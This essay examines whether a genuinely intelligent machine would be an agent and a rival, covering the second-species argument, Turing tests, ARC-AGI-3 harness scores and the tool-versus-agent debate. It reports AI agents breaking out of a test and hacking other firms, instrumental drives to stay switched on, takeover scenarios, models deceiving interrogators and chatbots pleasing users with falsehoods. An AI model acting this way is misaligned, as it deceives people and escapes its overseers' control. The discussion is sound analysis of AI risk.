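# When an AI system would count as a genuine intelligence rather than a tool, and whether it would then be a threat

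## The claim that real machine intelligence would be a rival, and its main terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translation, medical diagnosis or writing software. Many people think AI is safe as long as it stays a tool. They think a machine with real intelligence would be a second intelligent species, and that it would be a danger to us because it would be stronger than we are.

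The view runs together four claims:

1. A machine could be genuinely intelligent.
2. A genuinely intelligent machine would be an agent and no longer a tool.
3. As an agent more capable than humans, it would compete with them for control.
4. Humans would lose.

Here, a **tool** is a system that carries out or informs a person's decisions and has no goals of its own. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the example of a knife, which does not decide what it cuts. An **agent** chooses and carries out actions towards a goal and adapts them when circumstances change.

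**General intelligence** is the ability to learn and reason across all or most domains. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon also include the ability to reflect on which goals are worth having. **Instrumental intelligence** is only skill at finding means to a goal, whatever the goal is. A machine could have a lot of it without ever evaluating whether its goal was good. Most warnings concern **superintelligence**, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a stronger condition than genuine intelligence, because a machine could be genuinely intelligent but not very capable. There would then be little reason to expect it to win a contest with humans.

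The claim that an agent would compete with anyone also needs an argument, and the usual one has two parts. The **orthogonality thesis** is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine kind. **Instrumental convergence** is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. By this reasoning, a machine whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would have a use for electricity that people also want.

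Informed people reject different steps of the argument. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability, may already exist. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he tells Mounk that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films, and ranks it with an alien landing. Ben Goertzel, who has helped to organise AGI research since the 2000s, expects machines to surpass us and is cheerful about it. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told Shapira that the orthogonality thesis is "very dishonest and misleading", and that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even from a nasty start. He added that he had tried to convince himself of this and had not quite managed. Shapira replied that humans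 and machines share one game board, so one side's success can rule out the other's. Goertzel called that a childish way to look at the universe. Both men assume that machines will become very capable, and disagree only about whether those machines would compete with us.

Each step assumes the ones before it, so the chance that all four are true is found by multiplying their probabilities. As an illustration, someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the whole chain 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. This method is easy to misuse, because a critic can make almost any prediction look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. There may also be ways to reach the same outcome without one of the steps.

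### Butler, Turing and Good

The oldest well-known version of the claim is Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published it as a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* in June 1863, under the name "Cellarius". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He suggested that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. He wrote that people were daily giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to machines what intellect had been to humans, and that in the course of ages humans would find themselves "the inferior race".

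Butler expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them well rather than kill them, because machines need humans to feed them, mend them and build their offspring. He then demanded that humans destroy every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke (Butler regrets that courtship between steam engines still seems remote), but its account of how machines take over is serious. His machines gain supremacy without wanting anything, because more and more people spend their lives tending them. If that can happen, humans could lose control without any machine becoming an agent.

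Osborne, in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, records that Butler reworked the letter into "The Book of the Machines", a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a lecture for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He reasoned that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers, because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on AI risk, lists this as a warning that machine takeover might quickly follow machine intelligence. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's thinking about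 intelligent machines, points out that he had just been discussing intellectuals afraid for their jobs, so the setting was lighter than the quotation suggests.

Turing was milder in a second BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951, where he allowed that humans might keep control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as saying that a machine that can think "might think more intelligently than we do". Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, he said "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". In both passages, Turing goes straight from machines thinking better than humans to machines taking control, or possibly taking control, without giving them a motive.

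In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, I. J. Good (1959), a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". Whether this led to utopia or human extermination would depend on how the machines handled it, and he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could build one better than itself, which could then do the same.

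Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote him tend to drop this condition, according to an article in Gizmodo. They also tend to leave out his opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good did not see a superior intelligence as inherently an enemy. He thought the outcome depended on whether the machine was docile, and he had no method for making it so.

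### Tegmark and Engels in 2026

Max Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its experimental agents had broken out of a test and hacked other firms. Tegmark used the news to restate the claim in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. He said that chatbots that "just sit there and answer questions" were outdated. The new systems had goals they could pursue in the world, he said, and people should think of them as "an alien type of being". He argued that humans keep other animals in zoos, and not the reverse, because "it tends to be the smarter species that dominates". He also said that the Chinese government would never tolerate a company that made "a new species" able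 to overthrow it.

This is the **second-species argument**, a label that goes back to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The argument is that machines more intelligent than humans would take control from us, as we took it from other animals. The same zoo comparison appears in an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), which adds the Neanderthals as an example and credits Turing with a warning about "a new species of superintelligent robots". This paraphrases Turing loosely, since his remark was about our own species being humbled. The comparison also leaves out the large difference that tigers did not design humans.

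Tegmark regards only some AI as a potential rival. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* reports a talk in which he named three powers: intelligence in some domain, generality and autonomy. **Autonomy** is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. He considers a system with one or two of these powers a controllable tool, and his examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars. He sees a danger of replacement when one system has all three. The list does not include the machine having its own goals, which was central to the argument in the July interview. The choice of test matters because a system with all three powers might still be working only on the task somebody gave it.

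Josh Engels used the same image that September. He had left the AGI safety team at Google DeepMind for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. The Indian Express' *We need more time* (2026) quotes his public post about "a terrifying chance that AI systems cause immense harm in the next five years", though he didn't put a number on that chance. He then spoke to the BBC. Лаврентьева's *ИИ может стать новым видом, который человек не сможет контролировать* ("AI may become a new species that humans cannot control", 2026), a report on the news site Vesti, describes the interview in Russian. According to this report, Engels said that in a sense it is better to think of AI as a second species that humans are bringing to life than as a technology, and that such a species would have many ways to gradually strip humanity of influence.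 Because his remarks were translated, one can rely on their sense but not their wording.

Engels fears **misaligned** systems, meaning systems that pursue goals in conflict with what their makers or users want. NDTV's *Immense Harm In 5 Years* reports that current models seem to him to be getting "less aligned over time, not more", and that he wants companies to slow development, not necessarily end it. Unlike the species image alone, his view makes the danger depend on a more capable agent having the wrong goals. His view is also not independent of Tegmark's, since he did his doctoral research in Tegmark's group, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers.

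Others in the industry reject this picture. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that the prospect of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science" (Khaleej Times, *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm*, 2026). Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, which is a reason to treat his verdict with caution but does not refute it. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) raise a more interesting objection in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's own institute. They expect that AGI may arrive as societies of agents, which people also live in and whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. In that case, there may be no single rival to lose to. People might still not be in charge of such a society, just as Butler's horses and dogs were not in charge of the one they shared with humans.

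### How a language model becomes a system that acts

Most of the systems in this dispute are built on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building an answer one token at a time. To train the model, engineers run it on enormous quantities of text and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

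In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, Stuart Russell says that the 2020 edition of the standard AI textbook, which he co-wrote, already described how to build transformers (the type of network in question) and train them on huge bodies of text. The models of that time wrote grammatical paragraphs, but nobody expected them to be true. Companies have since made the models far larger and added a training stage that rewards some answers over others. Russell complains that this stage has taught chatbots to please the user, even with falsehoods.

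A bare model does nothing between questions. It also has no internal loop through which a thought could circulate. In Sana Labs' *Max Tegmark*, Tegmark contrasted it with the brain, saying, "There are no loops in a transformer." A chatbot's statements about its wishes are poor evidence that it has any, because it will play whatever role the conversation calls for. Scientific American's *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness* gives the example of a towel seller on a beach in Rio de Janeiro. The company's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, can also shape these statements.

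Engineers add the missing loop with a **harness**, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. Suppose the task is to repair a web shop's payment page. The harness gives the model the task and a list of commands it may use, such as "open this file" or "run this test". If the model's output contains a command, the harness carries it out on a real computer, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and runs the model again. If the first repair fails, that text includes the error message, and the model will probably produce a different repair. The harness can also save notes to a file and feed them back hours later. The cycle continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

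Whoever sets up the harness also decides how much autonomy the system has, since the software can be set to require a person's approval for every command or for none. **Goal-directedness**, which is separate from autonomy, is how well a system's behaviour is explained and predicted by supposing that it aims at something. For example, supposing that the system is trying to get the payment page working predicts its second attempt fairly well, whether or not anything inside it resembles wanting.

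All this casts doubt on the inference from intelligence to agency. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run a company's computers in a harness, with no change in how intelligent it is. People deliberately add this modest kind of agency without waiting for genuine intelligence, because a system that acts is more useful than one that only answers. Tegmark's phrase "goals of its own" requires something stronger, that a model acquires goals in training that nobody gave it. Whether this happens is still an open question.

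### Knowing in time, and the evidence for each step

Accepting all four steps leaves open whether people could tell that a machine was nearing the dangerous level before it got there. Companies try to address this with a **capability threshold**, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which they are to treat a system as dangerous. One common measure of ability is METR's **time horizon**, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon doesn't measure the model's goals. If Good's intelligence explosion is possible, it would also shorten the warning, because ability would grow fastest just before the threshold.

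Different kinds of evidence are relevant to different parts of the claim. Conceptual and formal arguments matter most for what counts as intelligence and whether a capable agent would seek control. They can establish what follows from an assumption, but not that any real machine fits it. Comparisons with other species are relevant to whether the more intelligent side wins, but hardly to whether a machine would compete with people in the first place. Laboratory experiments can show whether models behave as if they had goals and protected them, under conditions the experimenters chose. Real incidents can provide evidence of the same behavior outside those conditions, though what happened and why is usually less clear. Forecasts and company thresholds are relevant to how much warning there would be. Surveys record what researchers and the public believe, which is evidence about the machines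 only to the extent that respondents have some way of knowing.

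## Tests and definitions of genuine intelligence

People who argue about whether a machine could be genuinely intelligent often have different conditions in mind. Some look only at behaviour, so they would count a machine that talks like an intelligent being as one. Others also care how the machine produces its words, because it might produce the right ones in the wrong way. Many AI researchers now look at how many kinds of task a system can handle and how quickly it learns a new one. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another, and some conditions matter more than others to whether it would be dangerous.

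### Behaviour: the Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Turing reasoned that we would then have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent, since we also judge other people's minds by what they say and do. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

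In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this three-party version with 126 students at the University of California, San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Interrogators talked to a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was the person. Over 1,023 games, they took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators weren't just guessing, was taken for the human in 23% of its games.

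Both successful models had instructions to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. Interrogators chose correctly in the other 64% and 62%, which is still within the 70% maximum that Turing predicted, although the students alone scored slightly above 70%.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, a language in which the researchers had expected a machine to struggle. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which met the criterion for a pass that the researchers had set beforehand. With so few games, however, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be from about 30% to 65%, so this is much weaker evidence than the American result.

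A larger problem is that a machine may pass without showing much intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from judging that the witness who didn't know something was the human, so GPT-4.5 had to hide its knowledge to win. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine is, and measures intelligence only indirectly. They add that it is an exacting test of whether a machine can deceive people about what they are talking to, an ability that could do harm whether or not the machine is intelligent.

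### What goes on inside: the Chinese Room and the lookup table

The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that behaving as if one understands is not enough for understanding, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. His answers read like a native speaker's, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, and that running a program therefore cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

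The best reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes may understand Chinese even if Searle, the man in the room, doesn't. He is only one part of the system, as a neuron is one part of a brain. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and left the room, he would contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. But this assumes that he would notice any understanding in his head. Defenders of the reply think the memorised program could amount to a second mind in his brain, with thoughts he cannot access.

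Working by hand at one arithmetic operation per second, Searle would need about 25,000 years to produce one token from a model the size of the LLaMa that Jones and Bergen tested. Such a model has 405 billion internal numbers and needs roughly 800 billion operations per token. Searle could fairly say that speed makes no difference to the principle. But his story is persuasive partly because we picture a man shuffling a few cards, and few people have reliable intuitions about a process this large. There is also no agreed test for understanding, so the argument cannot settle whether any particular model has it.

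The American philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers, not only on the answers themselves. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that would fit into a test of fixed length, all written down in advance by programmers. When the judge types a message, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with exactly what has been said so far and outputs the next line. It would pass the test, although the programmers had done all the thinking.

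One objection is that nobody could build this machine. If a conversation runs to 100 words and ten different words could sensibly come next at each point, there are 10^100 conversations to store, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real machine that passes has to work out answers it hasn't stored, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Block's point about the definition survives, because he only needed the machine to be conceivable. But since such a machine can't be built, passing a long and varied test is good evidence of something more than lookup.

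A language model is not Block's machine, since its billions of numbers are far too few to hold such a list. But it can memorise particular passages, including the questions and answers of published tests, so a high score may come partly from memory. To rule this out, researchers need tasks that the model cannot have seen.

### Generality and learning

Richard Ngo, who named the second-species argument, described three ways to think about generality in his interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. A system could count as general if it can cope with a wide range of environments, learn a new task from a few examples, or act coherently for days or months. He thought these went together, because in each case memorised tricks are not enough and the system has to "get more out of less". METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure something close to the third.

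Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the idea of a wide range of environments into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its total reward stays within a fixed limit.
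- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives, and it halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth.
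- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence, the weighted total of its rewards.

An agent scores well if it succeeds in many environments, with most of the credit coming from simple ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that a contrived choice of language can give almost the maximum score to any agent that a computer can run.

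The formula still shows what this kind of definition leaves out. It includes nothing about understanding. The reward comes from outside the agent, so an agent could score highly without ever considering whether the reward was worth having. Müller and Cannon count that kind of reflection as part of general intelligence. The formula also applies only to agents, so anyone who defines intelligence this way has already assumed the link between intelligence and agency that the second step of the claim is supposed to establish.

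The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at a task by training it on enough data. A chess program may become unbeatable after millions of practice games and still be unable to play draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how much the new tasks differ from those it has met before. By this definition, if two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, the one who needed fewer practice games is more intelligent.

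### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over the harness

Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests around this idea. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls efficiency "a fundamental aspect in the measurement of intelligence" and sets out the plan for ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error.

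According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games. An AI's score on each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, capped at 100%. If the human took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 scores 1%. Thinking between moves does not count as an action.

The human in this calculation was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

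At the launch the best model scored 0.37%, a figure that ARC Prize's April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaced with 0.50%, for a model from the AI company Anthropic. The scores then rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Standard | 30.2% |
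| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The last two rows differ only in the harness and in how much reasoning the testers allowed the model. In July, OpenAI had complained that the Standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not its earlier reasoning, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

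ARC Prize had a good reason for using a plain harness. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Opus 4.6 used a harness that engineers had built by hand and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The engineers had supplied the intelligence needed for the familiar game. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain no hints about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted this distinction, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

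TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness. The article is right that people should not compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since they come from different harnesses. But its headline overstates the harness's role. Similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, admittedly on the public games, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a test that denies an AI system this memory is not obviously fairer.

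ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline here is the median among players who finished the level, which is easier to beat than the second-best of ten. Even so, the result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people.

Actions within a game are only part of what Chollet's definition counts as experience. The models' makers had trained them on an enormous amount of text, and may also have trained them on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller, and it did worse than its predecessor when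 a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are a reason to doubt that general ability rose as fast as the scores did, though they don't prove that Anthropic trained for the test.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is general intelligence

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day look back on Astra as the start of AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI claims on its launch page that Astra has reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. This result would not establish that Astra is AGI even by OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work.

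ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In April, Chollet said that a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose rapidly within five months. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says it warned from the start that a perfect score would not be proof. That position is consistent with what Chollet said in April, but it means that no score on the test could have shown that AGI had arrived. The test's games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

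Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, is more doubtful. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive. While playing a game, Astra wrote itself notes in a compact code, such as "retract10 to2", that recorded how parts of the game worked. Marcus felt vindicated by this because he had argued for years that AI would need explicit symbolic models of this kind. But he thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He labelled all of this "VERY tentative".

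Marcus gave his reason for expecting such failures in an earlier essay, *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. He argued that mathematics and programming are special cases because a computer can check the answers and generate endless practice problems. Nobody can check a military strategy this way. The argument is plausible, and it explains why progress has been uneven. It applies less well to ARC-AGI-3, whose games are unfamiliar, though a computer can check them too.

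Others disagree mostly about how to define AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language", since a model that predicts text well can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Both could accept every score in the table above and still disagree, whereas further testing could disprove Marcus's prediction about open-ended work.

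### Whether intelligence lies on one scale

People who call a machine "more intelligent than humans" assume that intelligence is a quantity, like weight. Ngo told Filan that this is a good first approximation. He cited a parody paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues for the plainly false conclusion that no machine could ever be bigger than a human, on the grounds that size has several dimensions, such as height and width, and no single criterion combines them. Ngo also compared intelligence to energy, which people used on a huge scale in the industrial revolution before they had a precise concept of it.

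The parody works against the argument that machines can't be superhuman because intelligence is a vague concept. A cargo ship beats a human on every dimension of size, so it is larger however we weight those dimensions. The parody doesn't help when one thing is ahead on some dimensions and behind on others, as a ladder is taller than a person but much lighter. Marcus raises this objection, saying that people who excel at mathematics may struggle with writing or human relationships. Musser separates generality from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

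*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition and scores each out of ten. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The overall score doesn't show how uneven GPT-5's abilities are. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores predate Astra.

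People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a single number such as IQ is informative. This may not hold for machines, whose abilities depend on what their makers trained them to do. A single scale may describe machines more accurately if they overtake people at everything, but until then, calling a model "smarter than humans" means little unless the speaker names the task.

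### Which conditions matter for danger

Searle applied his argument to the fear of machines in a 2014 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, where he wrote that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, so they could not rise up against us out of malice. He may be right about malice, but a machine can defeat people without it. A chess program beats every human player, and hardly anyone thinks that it understands what a king is or wants to win. A system that could plan equally well in business, politics or war would beat its opponents in the same way, whether or not it understood or wanted anything. Understanding matters to how we should treat a machine, and perhaps to whether it could reflect on its goals, but it is a poor guide to who would win.

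Generality and learning are the conditions most relevant to danger, because a rival would have to handle situations it wasn't trained for. Memory also matters, because a system that forgets its discoveries would struggle to carry out a plan over months. The software around a model, called a harness, can supply some of this memory, so testing the model alone may underestimate what the whole system can do.

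Even ARC-AGI-3 does not test an AI against an opponent who adapts, which would be important in a contest with humans. Its games follow fixed rules and do not adjust to stop the player. The interrogator in a Turing test does try to expose the machine, but only for five minutes and with nothing at stake except the verdict.

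## How tools are told apart from agents

A machine could meet every condition for intelligence and still only answer questions. Whether it would also have to be an agent is a separate dispute, much of which goes back to 2012. That year Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a small research group concerned with superintelligence and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute.

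### The Google Maps argument

Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute assumed any AGI would be an agent. His counterexample, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. Drivers who dislike the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky argued that the program has no reason to trick them, because it isn't trying to get them to drive anywhere.

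He described a tool and an agent as programs that share their first step:

1. Both calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, such as the chance of arriving on time, from a fixed set of data.
2. The tool then displays that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can always write a version that only displays its results. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this, so people should expect AGI to be a tool by default. He also answered the usual objections. A tool could help to improve its own code for a set number of rounds and then stop. If it needed more data, it could list what was missing for people to collect. Some developers might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought the remedy was security against reckless people, not a theory of friendly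 machines.

Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but very hard to program. Karnofsky's tool would have to work out what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, find good plans without checking every possible plan, and explain the plan it found, and nobody knew how to build any of these four parts. Explaining a plan is harder than it looks. The full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that it will work. A laboratory could at least test the protein, but nobody could run such a test on a plan to reorganise an economy.

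Designers might therefore require plans that people find understandable or acceptable. The program would then be searching for outputs that have a certain effect on people, which Karnofsky wanted to avoid. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program confidently reports that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

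Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took this further in *Tools versus agents*. A superintelligent tool's best plan might be a long series of computer commands, which people could judge only by the tool's own summary. Safety would then depend almost entirely on the rules for writing summaries. Armstrong also pointed out that people abandon a plan once it starts to look bad. A tool that ranks plans by what they would achieve in practice will therefore give low scores to plans that alarm people halfway through, and the top of its list will be mostly plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

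Whether this happens depends on what the program is optimising. A commenter under Armstrong's post objected that Karnofsky's tool only reports which plan would raise the quantity most. It does not aim to raise the quantity itself, and its calculation ignores how the report affects the reader. That is true of Google Maps. It is less true of a chatbot because, as Russell complained, its training favours answers that please. Even a chatbot with no power to act may therefore produce answers selected for their effect on people.

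The two men also disagreed about ordinary software. Yudkowsky noted that a computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input. Most code acts without human approval, and we overestimate how much of it waits for approval because that is the part we see. This is a good reply to Karnofsky's claim that software usually runs as a tool, but not to his claim that it could run as one.

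Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he announced that he had changed his mind about the risks of AI, and a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons. He had expected AI researchers to use the tool argument against warnings about superintelligence, but he hadn't seen any of them do so. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it when its actions succeed. He thought this might make an agent easier to build than a tool. Finally, his tool was supposed to display its reasoning, but it was very hard to see how modern neural networks reached their answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

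*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 post, treats Karnofsky's default picture as a testable forecast. The forecast's record is mixed. General-purpose AI did first reach the public as a program that answered questions, and the two steps are still separable, because a command in a model's output is only text until a harness runs it. But the transparent scores he imagined never arrived, and companies soon added the second step with harnesses, which are simple loops around a model. Karnofsky had already conceded in 2011 to Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, that putting such a loop around a tool would probably make it an agent.

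### Why tools turn into agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that programmers won't want to write tools, even if they always can, because agents are more profitable and acting makes a system better at learning.

The economic reason is that people rarely want advice for its own sake, and having a person approve each step slows the process down. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to arrive. As an AI system gets faster, its owner has a stronger reason to remove the approval step. Suppose the system takes nine minutes to prepare an order and a manager takes one minute to approve it. Removing the approval would save 10% of the time. If a better model prepares the order in five seconds, the whole process takes 65 seconds, and removing the approval would save 92% of the time.

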